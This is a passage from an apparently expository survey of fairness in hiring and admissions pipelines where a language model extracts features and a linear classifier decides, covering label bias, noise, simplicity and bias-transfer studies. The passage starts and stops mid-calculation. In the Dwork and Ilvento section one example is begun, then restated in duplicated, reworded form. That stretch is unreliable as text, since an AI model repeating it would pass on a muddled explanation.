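(0.7 × 0.3) − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.12

Among applicants with another combination, 40% were men, and their labels were off by

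(0.4 × 0.3) − (0.6 × 0.3) = −0.06

An ideal classifier reproduces both errors, because its task is to predict labels. If swapping the cues in a file changes its features from the second combination to the first, the predicted score rises by 0.18, even if people with the two combinations are equally good on average. The general formula is

gap = gap with correct labels + (average label error for men − average label error for women) × change in the probability that the features belong to a man

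In the example, this gives 0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the classifier had a gap of 0.05 even with correct labels, the total gap would be 0.23.

The label bias is multiplied by the change in probability, so the labels add nothing to the gap if the features don't change when the cues are swapped. If the features reveal gender completely, the labels add the full difference of 0.6 to the gap. Embeddings of real applications revealed gender almost completely in Isley and colleagues' data.

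Even a fair extractor that makes no mistakes can lead to a biased classifier. For example, the extractor might correctly record that an applicant captained a women's chess club, and a classifier trained on biased labels would then give that fact a negative weight.

Biased labels can also distort the weights in a way that a correspondence test doesn't detect, as in Isley and colleagues' example of public service. To illustrate with numbers, suppose there are equally many men and women, and 30% of the men and 60% of the women have done public service. The extractor records public service without error, public service adds 0.5 points to an applicant's true quality, and no other feature is related to gender. The managers' errors are the same as before.

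Two-thirds of the applicants with public service are women, so their labels are too low by 0.1 on average. About 64% of the applicants without it are men, so their labels are too high by about 0.08. The fitting procedure compares these two sets of labels and gives public service a weight of

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.32

This classifier undervalues public service by the same amount for men and women, but women have done it twice as often, which lowers their average score by about 0.05 points relative to men's. Swapping the names and pronouns in a file doesn't change the classifier's score, because the public service in the file stays the same.

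The formula for biased labels is exact only when its assumptions hold. If managers underrate women mainly in technical jobs, for example, the error in the labels depends on the file as well as the group, and the gap could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. In addition, a linear classifier trained on a few hundred files will only approximate the average label for each combination of features.

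### Missing features

The first term in the formula, the gap with correct labels, is not always zero, because the features may omit something that matters for the job and is more common in one group.

Suppose public service is worth a full point of quality and the labels are correct, but the rubric omits public service. Suppose also that another item, membership of a women's organisation, is "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man. If public service adds 0.6 points to women's average quality and 0.3 to men's, the fitting procedure gives the membership item a weight of 0.3. Each person then gets credit for the average public service of their gender, whatever they have actually done, so changing a file's apparent gender changes its score by 0.3.

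If the designer adds public service to the rubric, that item gets its proper weight of 1 and the membership item's weight falls to 0. Deleting the membership item instead would also close the gap in the correspondence test, but the classifier still wouldn't give anyone credit for their own public service.

The direction of the gap depends on which quality the features omit. If that quality were more common among men, the classifier would give membership of a women's organisation a negative weight. Amazon's penalty for the word "women's" could have arisen this way from unbiased records. In the admissions data, a classifier trained on embeddings and the real scores favoured women, and the gap disappeared once rubric features were added.

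Adding features that the rubric may have missed can therefore help identify the cause of a group gap. If the gap closes, their absence probably caused it. If it remains, the labels may be biased, or the rubric may still lack an important feature.

### Random measurement error

Even when the rubric includes the right feature, the extractor may measure it badly. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) studies random error that averages to zero and is equally large for everyone. It treats an omitted feature as the extreme case of infinite noise.

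With a single feature, random error shrinks the fitted weight:

fitted weight = true weight × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true feature, a measure of how widely it is spread, and N is the variance of the noise. When noise makes up more of the observed variation, a high score is weaker evidence about the person, so the weight is smaller.

Smaller weights can affect groups differently. In Khani and Liang's example, the average true score is 1 in one group and 4 in the other, and the lower-scoring group is twice as large. True scores have a variance of 8/3 across the whole population. The outcome equals the true score, so the correct weight is 1, but noise with a variance of 1 reduces the fitted weight to

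(8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11

This pulls everyone's prediction towards the overall average of 2. The classifier underestimates the higher-scoring group by 0.55 points on average and overestimates the lower-scoring group by 0.27. The errors differ between the groups even though the noise is the same for everyone. Collecting more data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

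The effect changes if the classifier is also given each person's group. It can then compare people with others in their own group, where true scores vary less and noise makes up more of the variation. In the same example, the weight on the score falls to 0.4, and being in the higher-scoring group adds 1.8 points. The classifier no longer over- or underestimates either group on average, but two people from different groups with identical true scores get predictions 1.8 points apart. As noise increases, the classifier relies less on the individual's score and more on the group.

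Embeddings and long rubrics often reveal group membership, which few designers would include as a feature. A noisy extractor can lead the classifier to use that information, even if the labels are correct and the noise isn't biased toward any group.

Noise in one feature can also increase the effect of bias in another. In a simple example, only experience affects job performance, and leadership scores have a correlation of 0.5 with experience but no effect of their own. With perfect measurement, experience gets a weight of 1 and leadership a weight of 0. If both features have a variance of 1 and the extractor adds noise with a variance of 0.5 to experience, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because the classifier now uses leadership as a second, indirect measure of experience. If the extractor also scores men 0.3 points higher on leadership, the predictions have a gap of 0.06 that would not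 exist if experience were measured accurately.

Khani and Liang tested their results on three datasets, covering school students' final grades, law students' grade averages and crime rates in US communities. They either added noise to every feature or left features out. This widened the difference in errors between groups in the school and crime data, where the groups had different averages and variances, but not in the law school data, where the groups were similar.

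They also reweighted the data to simulate the groups becoming more alike. The difference in errors disappeared at once when group membership wasn't a feature, but faded more slowly when it was, because the classifier had learned from the old population how much to add for each group. An employer using weights fitted several years ago could face the same problem if its applicants have since changed.

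### Errors that differ between groups

Random error predictably shrinks a weight, but differential error can push an estimate in either direction. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects than an older one. Three automated annotators each read the notes of 10,000 patients and recorded whether a side effect had occurred. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on logistic regression's log-odds scale.

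| Errors in recording side effects | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors for 15% of all patients | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second annotator was much more accurate than the first but gave a worse estimate, which made the drug look far safer than it was. The second and third annotators were almost equally accurate but erred in opposite directions.

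Real studies show similar effects. Yang and Wang re-analysed a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 young schoolchildren in the United States, replacing the human graders' essay scores with those of eight language models. The programme appeared to help whichever model's scores were used, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, results from some models matched the original finding and results from others supported the opposite conclusion.

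In all these cases, the errors were in the outcome, not the features. The cases therefore apply most directly to pipelines where a language model also writes the training labels, or where an auditor uses one to measure a gap between groups.

If the error in a feature differs between groups, it can also reverse a comparison between them. Suppose women's true clarity averages 3.4 and men's 3.3. An extractor that scores women 0.2 too low will give them an average of 3.2, making men look like the clearer writers. Changing the weight on clarity can't restore the right order, because the same weight applies to everyone's score.

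Other features can sometimes cancel the extractor's bias. Suppose the labels are correct, another feature reveals gender, and women do better than their clarity scores suggest. If the classifier puts a weight of 0.3 on clarity, fitting it to the labels will add back 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points for women, which exactly cancels the bias. Deleting the feature that reveals gender would then bring the bias back. I would not rely on this in hiring, where the labels are often past decisions. If managers underrated women too, nothing in the labels would lead the classifier to add the points back.

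### What a simple classifier cannot do

The second stage can't create information about group membership. The decision depends only on the features, so anyone who can guess a person's group from the decision can guess at least as well from the features, by first calculating the decision. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. In terms of mutual information, with X for the features, Ŷ for the decision and A for the group,

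I(Ŷ, A) ≤ I(X, A)

The inequality holds for any classifier, simple or complex, as long as X includes all the classifier's inputs, such as a postcode from the application form.

This protection is limited because the inequality restricts how much the decision reveals about a person's group, not how much the group affects the decision. Suppose every woman scores 3.59 and every man 3.61. The difference is tiny, but the scores already reveal everyone's sex. A cut-off of 3.6 gives every man an interview and rejects every woman, without adding any information about sex.

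Weights can magnify a difference in the same way. Suppose 40% of women and 2% of men list netball on their résumés. If netball is one of 20 yes/no features with equal weights of 0.05, it changes the gap between the groups' average scores by 0.019 points. If training on biased labels gives netball a weight of −1, it changes the gap by 0.38 points.

### Simplicity and inequity

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplifying a model can make its decisions both less accurate and less equitable, though people often hope that a simple, readable model will also be fairer.

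The paper's model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. People with the same features have the same true quality, whatever their group. The disadvantaged group's share falls at each higher level of quality, and no two sets of people have the same average quality by coincidence. A simple rule uses some features and ignores others. It puts everyone who matches on the features it uses into the same cell and gives them the cell's average quality as a score. Accuracy means the average quality of the people selected, and equity means the disadvantaged group's share of them.

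Under these conditions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as good on both accuracy and equity however many people are selected, and better on both for some number. Adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignores it provably raises accuracy and lowers equity. An employer who cares only about quality has no reason to know anyone's group when full information is available, but does after simplification, because group membership helps predict whatever the rule leaves out.

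We can show how this works by adding numbers to one of the paper's examples. There are 500 applicants from each group, and the productive applicants are those with both a degree and a good portfolio. In the advantaged group, 90% have a degree and 80% have a good portfolio, compared with 10% and 20% in the disadvantaged group. The two traits are independent within each group. Of the 500 people with a degree, 450 come from the advantaged group, of whom 360 are productive, and 50 come from the disadvantaged group, of whom 10 are productive. The table shows the expected results of hiring 100 people under four rules.

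| Rule | Productive hires | Hires from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a degree | 74 | 10 |
| People with a degree, advantaged group first | 80 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with both traits first, then anyone else with a degree | 76 | 17 |
| Anyone with both traits | 100 | 3 |

The degree-only rule does worse on both measures than the rule that first picks out the strongest disadvantaged applicants. It also gives the employer a reason to favour the advantaged group, because doing so would raise the number of productive hires from 74 to 80.

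The last row shows that a fuller rule isn't always more equitable in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense. Using both traits makes every hire productive and gives all productive applicants the same chance, but it reduces the disadvantaged group's share of hires. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out this possibility. Their theorem guarantees only that some more complex rule is better on both measures, and in this example that rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

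When a rule can use only a few features, group membership can be more useful than a feature that affects quality. In another of their examples, a person is productive if they have at least two of three traits. If each trait is present in 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the other, and the groups are equally large, selecting people who have one particular trait gives a workforce that is 91.0% productive. Selecting only on membership in the advantaged group gives 97.2%, although group membership itself has no effect on productivity.

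Restricting what employers know can have similar effects outside the model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial disparities in callbacks rose significantly where policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers began using race to guess whether applicants had a record.

The theorems apply more naturally to a short rubric than to the regression that follows it. Reducing a long application to a few scores puts people who differ in important ways into the same cell. A college that drops admissions essays, for example, gives disadvantaged students who write excellent ones no way to show it. But a linear classifier adds up weighted features and doesn't necessarily give each cell its true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say their results don't cover linear approximation and leave it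 as an open question.

The result also depends on the assumption about disadvantage. In one example, the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower average quality (0.174 against 0.182) but more of the very best applicants. Ignoring one of the two features then creates an incentive to favour that group rather than discriminate against it. It may be hard to know which case applies to a real applicant pool.

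Experiments give the idea some support. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) used data about law students, incomes and crime, and found that more complex models generally had more similar accuracy across groups, with no significant improvement in a couple of cases and no sign of harm. In their survey *SoK* (2023), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues describe a study that varied the number of features instead. Its results depended heavily on how group membership, the other features and the labels were correlated. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between simplicity and fairness is complex and varies with the data.

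### Why fair parts can make an unfair whole

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a system can be unfair even if its parts each pass a fairness test, so testing the extractor and the classifier separately is not enough in general. The paper mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose of a task to have similar chances of a good outcome.

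One of their examples concerns averages across groups. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to pass, so the average is also 75%. Now let everyone take the test twice, with independent results, and require only one pass. In group B the chance becomes

1 − 0.25² = 93.75%

Suppose two groups take a test twice, with independent results. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance of passing each time and the rest always pass. In group B, everyone has a 75% chance. Both groups therefore have the same average pass rate on each test. If people need to pass at least once, 87.5% of group A succeed, compared with 93.75% of group B. If they must pass both times, group A comes out ahead, by 62.5% to 56.25%. Which group loses depends on how the results are combined.

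Another example is advertisers competing for the same space on a web page. A job advertiser might bid equally for all qualified people, while a seller of household goods bids more for new mothers. New mothers will then see fewer job ads than equally qualified people. If the job advertiser responds by bidding more for women in general, the average for women may recover while new mothers still see fewer job ads.

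Dwork and Ilvento studied competing tasks, combinations of yes/no decisions, and selecting fixed numbers of people. They did not study a language model that supplies features to a regression. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes related work by Bower and colleagues on multi-step hiring and promotion, where models that are fair on their own can produce an unfair final outcome. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) applies the argument to systems in which one model's output is another's input, which include the two-stage pipeline.

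If the extractor gives both versions of a file identical features, any classifier that uses only those features is guaranteed to treat the two versions identically. This guarantee doesn't cover equally qualified people whose files differ, as the public service example showed. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that seem unfair on their own can form a fair system, and the classifier that added back 0.06 points for women is a small example. Someone who tested only the extractor would have rejected that pipeline and accepted the one that undervalued public service.

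## Experiments on whether upstream bias reaches the final decision

Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether a language model's biases reach the classifiers built on it. In most experiments, they change how biased the model is, build a classifier on top, and check whether the classifier's decisions change too.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

These experiments test an idea that Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The hypothesis is that a model learns stereotypes during pre-training, its first training on a huge body of general text, and that these stereotypes lead to harmful behaviour in the task-specific model built from it. Researchers measure upstream bias in the pre-trained model, for example as a tendency to complete "___ is a nurse" with "she", and downstream bias in the task-specific model's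 final decisions.

To build the task model, developers can freeze the pre-trained model and train only a new classifier on its outputs, as in a two-stage pipeline, or they can fine-tune the whole model on the task's labels, which also changes how it represents text. Most of the early language-model experiments used full fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about the two-stage pipeline.

### Early tests with language models

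Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether developers could reduce bias once in an upstream model and pass on the benefit to later classifiers. Hate-speech detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they mention a group. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech from one website while penalising it for relying on the names of groups. They then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on posts from another website, without the penalty. In a similar experiment, they tried to stop detectors of toxic posts from flagging African American English.

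The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each detector classified as harmless. The test texts were New York Times sentences that mention a group for the hate-speech detectors, and tweets in African American English for the toxicity detector.

| Downstream task | No upstream training | Upstream training without mitigation | Upstream mitigation, then full fine-tuning | Upstream mitigation, then frozen |
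|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 72.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 84.5 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | 73.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Toxic posts | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 64.8 |

With full fine-tuning, upstream mitigation helped on all three tasks, though some of the gains are uncertain because the two hate-speech figures in the first column have error margins of 7 and 10 points. Part of the improvement also came from extra training. On a separate set of template sentences, upstream mitigation lowered a measure of uneven false alarms on the Gab task from 20.0 to 12.2, but upstream training without mitigation also lowered it, to 14.0.

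Mitigation carried over less well between dissimilar tasks. Jin and colleagues reduced gender bias in a model that predicted occupations, then fine-tuned it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 after the same training without mitigation. But a model that was never trained on the occupation task had a gap of 8.0 points.

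The last column of the table is closest to a two-stage pipeline. Freezing the model should have preserved the benefit of mitigation, but it helped on only one task and hurt on the other two. Freezing also made the detectors less accurate on all three. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less expressive and so more likely to rely on simple but misleading patterns. The comparison included no frozen model without mitigation, so we can't tell how much of the upstream improvement reached the frozen classifiers.

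Steed and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about upstream mitigation. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they changed the upstream bias by adding random noise to the word embeddings, projecting out a bias direction, or replacing the pre-trained weights with random ones.

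These changes had little effect on the occupation classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to correctly recognise surgeons described as "he" as those described as "she", no matter how much of the bias direction the researchers removed. Even at 50 times the standard strength, the gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original gaps. A model with no pre-training had much the same gaps. On the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink.

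Upstream and downstream bias were nevertheless correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes that appear in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data. In a regression that included both sources, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies using "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one mitigation produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

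Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't fix the problem either. When Steed and colleagues equalised the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the gaps barely changed. The balanced biographies could still describe men and women differently.

The toxicity task provides the study's best evidence that pre-training matters. Steed and colleagues removed every comment mentioning certain groups from the fine-tuning data. A model without pre-training then lost its original pattern of bias, but the pre-trained model's bias still correlated with its original pattern at 0.93. The pre-trained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because the word often appeared as an insult in the pre-training data. Upstream bias can therefore persist when the fine-tuning data contain nothing to contradict it.

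### Frozen features in image models

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) directly compares training a linear classifier on features from a frozen network with fine-tuning the whole network. The experiments use images, but the frozen version has the same structure as a simple classifier trained on a language model's features.

They first introduced an artificial bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs used for pre-training, so the network learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to new tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding a square to a test image made the adapted classifiers more likely to misclassify it, and the effect was stronger with frozen features than with full fine-tuning.

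Next, they tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to the new task's training images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but some of it remained when the features were frozen.

Salman and colleagues explain why bias can survive with an example from linear models. Suppose a classifier starts with weights w from an earlier task and learns from new examples. Each example x with label y changes the weights by

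−η (σ(w · x) − y) x

where η is the size of the training step and σ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. The change is always a multiple of x. If a direction v, such as the yellow square, is absent from every new example, then v · x = 0 and training never changes the weight on v. This resembles what happened to the word "gay" when Steed and colleagues removed it from the fine-tuning data.

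A downstream classifier in a two-stage pipeline usually starts without old weights, so any bias it inherits comes from the features. If a frozen network's feature for how old a face looks is higher for men than for women of the same age, a new classifier that predicts age will pass on the difference unless other features reveal sex clearly enough for the classifier to learn a correction.

A test by Salman and colleagues on celebrity photographs fits this account. They pre-trained a network on a set with too many old men and young women, then froze the network and trained a new classifier on a set balanced by gender and age. The classifier was still more likely to call men old and women young.

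The researchers also found that biases transferred when they had not planted any. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, includes a category for tennis balls. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to another standard task were sensitive to yellow circles pasted onto the images, although that task had no tennis balls. Networks trained only on the new task were not sensitive to the circles.

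### Bias under prompting

Today, people usually instruct extractors through a prompt and leave their weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's original biases persist in this setting. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the difference between how often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male and how often it did when the pronoun was female.

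They calculated this difference for 40 occupations in two ways, first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the sentence and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for each of four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. On a separate set of questions about other characteristics, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Several prompts designed to reduce bias helped in some cases, but none worked consistently.

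A high correlation means the same occupations are biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still change. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0% to 11.2% when the prompt included a few solved examples. With solved examples, the smaller Llama 3 8B's bias fell from 27.7% to 5.6% on sentences with only one correct answer, but stayed at about 46% on ambiguous ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that checkable rubric items are safer.

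Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and some correlation was likely because the same model judged the same kind of sentence both times. The result shows that prompting alone does not remove stereotypes from an extractor's answers, which makes the first step of inheritance more plausible. The experiment has no downstream classifier, so it does not measure how much bias one would pass on.

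### Frozen embeddings before and after unlearning

*Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the language-model version of the pipeline. It turned records about people's employment, income and credit risk into short sentences, such as "sex is male" and "age is 27". Three frozen language models converted the sentences into embeddings, and logistic regression made predictions from the embeddings.

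The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models that had unlearned some stereotypes. They trained each model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?", making the stereotypical answer ("men") less likely and the opposite answer more likely. Another term in the training objective pushed the two probabilities towards equality so that the bias wouldn't reverse. For Llama 3.1, the gap between the two answers on questions about poverty fell from 0.560 to 0.059.

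The table shows the difference in positive prediction rates between men and women, in percentage points, before and after unlearning. For comparison, it includes a logistic regression trained on the original records without any language model.

| Task | Original records | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 21.5 | 8.4 → 7.1 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 7.5 → 6.3 |
| Income | 32.6 | 30.2 → 29.9 | 30.3 → 30.1 | 30.3 → 30.2 |
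| Credit risk | 9.5 | 7.9 → 7.3 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 3.8 → 2.4 |

Unlearning reduced the gap in eight of the nine comparisons, which is some evidence that upstream bias reached the decisions. But removing about 90% of Llama's measured bias about poverty lowered its employment gap by only 15% and its income gap by 1%. Gemma 2 became less fair on credit risk, with its gap in equalized odds rising from 9.4 to 14.1 points. The figures are averages over three splits of the data, so the smallest changes could easily be noise.

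Arzaghi and colleagues report a much larger improvement of up to 82%, but that figure comes from combining unlearning with counterfactual data augmentation. Augmentation copies every training record with the person's sex reversed and the label unchanged, so sex alone no longer helps to predict the label. The combination cut Llama's employment gap from 8.0 points to 1.4 but still left an income gap of 28.8 points.

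The income gap was about as large without a language model as with one, so most of it probably came from the records. Unlearning weakened the association between men and wealth, but every record stated the person's sex, so the embeddings could still show who was a man, and the classifier could learn from the labels to use that information.

### The language model deciding alone

Letting the language model decide, instead of adding a simple classifier, gave poor accuracy in the credit-risk experiment by Butler and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 read credit reports and judged whether each applicant was at risk of default. On test sets with equal numbers of safe and risky applicants, it was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. It called 81% of the applicants at risk, so it caught most of the risky ones but recognised only 14% to 26% of the safe ones.

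Butler and colleagues then had the same model answer ten yes/no questions about each report and trained a logistic regression on the answers. Accuracy rose to 69.0%, and the classifier did about equally well on safe and risky applicants. A difference of 18 points is convincing even with only about 100 applicants in each test set.

The direct judgement was biased towards one answer, not against a demographic group. A second stage corrects this kind of bias as easily as it corrects general harshness, but it does not automatically correct for an extractor that answers yes too readily for one group. Butler and colleagues did not compare results across groups, and they say a lender would need to check for proxy discrimination before using the system.

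The questions also required little judgement from the language model. The one with the largest weight asked whether an applicant's revolving debt exceeded 40 on the report's scale, and another asked about having fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. The reports include these figures, so a credit officer or a line of code could check the answers. This classifier's success is therefore weak evidence about a rubric that asks a model to judge leadership or professionalism.

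Simple models were not more accurate on every task. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted news stories into four topics with 89.7% accuracy when it classified them directly, compared with 81.3% for logistic regression on the features it extracted. Topics such as sport and business need little explanation, so the model could do well without learning from labels.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares predictions between groups on six tasks with tabular data. The gap between groups in favourable predictions was 48.3% smaller with conventional machine-learning methods than with language models that made the predictions themselves, and the gap in true-positive rates was 59.6% smaller. The conventional methods were also more accurate overall. But they used the original tables, so the comparison shows an advantage of leaving the language model out, not of using it as an extractor.

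*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares two kinds of features more directly. It trained fairness-constrained classifiers on income data, using either a few features obtained by prompting Llama 3.1 or the same model's embeddings. The prompted features gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and sometimes did better than the original tabular data. Much of the advantage came from having few features, which reduced the training data the classifier needed. The fairness methods also worked better when the features explicitly included group membership, though a designer may be unable or unwilling to use it.

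### Housing placements for homeless people

In one recent case, the language model was both more accurate and fairer than the simple model. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied predictions of the best housing that 471 clients of a homelessness charity would reach by 2021, from remaining on the street to permanent supported housing. They compared a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the same task.

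The table shows how far groups' true-positive rates differed from the overall rates, in percentage points. The groups were defined by race or sex.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with case-note summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the summaries helped the language model reduce disparities. The random forest did not receive the summaries, although its inputs included a few yes/no facts taken from the notes, such as whether a client had refused services. The fairer result could therefore come from the extra information, the more complex model or both. Training the forest on features taken from the summaries would help separate these explanations.

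The test set was also very small, with only 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, which leaves roughly 14 women spread over four housing outcomes. A different prediction for one woman could change a true-positive rate by 25 points or more. The gaps were also unstable. When Lee and colleagues added a prompt that stressed each client's earlier housing, accuracy stayed at 68.6% but the largest gap rose from 9.7 to 47.0 points.

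A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Before fine-tuning, and without summaries, the 70-billion-parameter model had an average gap of only 1.2 points, but its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four outcomes.

### Whether cheaper models repeat the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested decision models as another replacement for an expensive language model. A decision model reads a text and a rubric and gives a probability for each permitted answer, without writing an explanation. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on about 5,000 rubric judgements that people had also made.

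The two kinds of model often made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong about a graded criterion, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. But of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of these errors may reflect unclear criteria.

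The study suggests that a second model from another company may fail to catch the extractor's mistakes, but it doesn't prove that cheap models inherit errors from language models. The Decider's training data included some examples labelled by a model closely related to one of the three language models, but the developers don't say how many. Jev's training data are secret. The study also didn't measure errors by demographic group. And decision models read the text themselves, so they are alternatives to the extractor rather than downstream classifiers.

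A language model can pass on bias by writing or labelling training data even if it has no part in the final system. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied this by training models on mixtures of real and generated text with varying amounts of gender and cultural bias. Its results varied too much across ten tasks to support a simple rule. The same risk arises in a two-stage pipeline if the designer has no records of past outcomes and asks a language model to supply the labels.

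### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because the studies allowed different parts of the system to change. Salman and colleagues planted the same bias in both of their designs, and balanced data removed it only when the whole network could adapt. Steed and colleagues' fine-tuning could change the features, so their negative result doesn't show that a frozen language model is harmless.

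The similarity between the upstream intervention and the later task also seems to matter. Jin and colleagues taught a model to rely less on the names of groups when detecting hate speech, and then used it to detect hate speech elsewhere. Arzaghi and colleagues removed stereotypes about who is rich or poor, which may have little to do with how a classifier predicts income from someone's age, job and working hours.

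Reducing a stereotype is also different from removing information about group membership. A classifier can learn prejudice from its labels even if the extractor has no stereotypes, as the label-bias formula showed, and Isley and colleagues expected this to happen with classifiers trained on their embeddings.

The studies also measured different things. Sivakumar and colleagues note that earlier studies often used unrelated measures for upstream and downstream bias, so a low correlation could mean either that bias didn't transfer or that the measures didn't match. They used the same measure for both and found strong correlations, but these describe the pattern of bias, not its size. Arzaghi and colleagues measured gaps between real men and women, which include differences in their records. A correspondence test on the same classifiers might have shown a larger relative effect of unlearning.

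Training can also make different models more alike. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that bias transferred inconsistently from image models connected to a frozen language model. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training on the combined task. The paper suggests that adapting to the same language model erased many of their differences, including those in bias. In a two-stage pipeline, the extractor doesn't adapt to the classifier, so replacing one extractor with another can still change which biases reach the decision.

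## Choosing the features as a way to control bias

In many of the transfer experiments, changing the language model had small or erratic effects on the final decisions. Designers can also control bias by limiting what the classifier receives. Redaction and erasure start with the whole file and try to remove whatever reveals group membership, which is hard because so many details correlate with it. Designers can instead give the classifier only the features that should count, such as grades, relevant experience and the strength of references. A first name or a liking for netball can then affect the decision only by changing the score for one of these features.

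### An admissions round with planted bias

The admissions study by Isley and colleagues is the fullest test of this approach. It used 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation, short essays, and structured data such as test scores. Admissions officers had scored every application from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17.

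The researchers treated these scores as the applicants' true quality and made biased copies of them. They added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They could then train a model on the biased scores and check its choices against the originals, which an employer with only biased records can't do.

The researchers compared two main kinds of features. For the embeddings, they ran the résumés, transcripts, letters and essays separately through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 numbers for each. Adding some structured data gave about 1,000 features. For the rubric, GPT-5 models scored every application on 396 items the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff. These items covered academic records and essay ratings. Another eight summarised work history, such as time spent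 in different sectors, and 39 covered the letters, such as how strongly the writer endorsed the applicant. Neither set included gender.

The second stage was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. A model trained on other applicants predicted each applicant's score, and the simulated program admitted the top 20%.

For the correspondence test, a language model made a male and a female version of each application by changing pronouns, titles, family terms and memberships of single-sex organisations, such as fraternities. The researchers also replaced each applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country.

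### The gap for a given amount of label bias

We can put the study's measurements into the earlier formula for biased labels. With embeddings and the original scores, the model favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points, so the gap with correct labels is −0.67. The planted errors average +b for men and −b for women, a difference of 2b. Changing an application's apparent gender altered the estimated probability that it came from a man by 0.912 on average. This is close to the maximum of 1, as the AUC of 0.996 for gender suggested. The formula becomes

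gap = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

If the labels favour men by b = 1, the gap is

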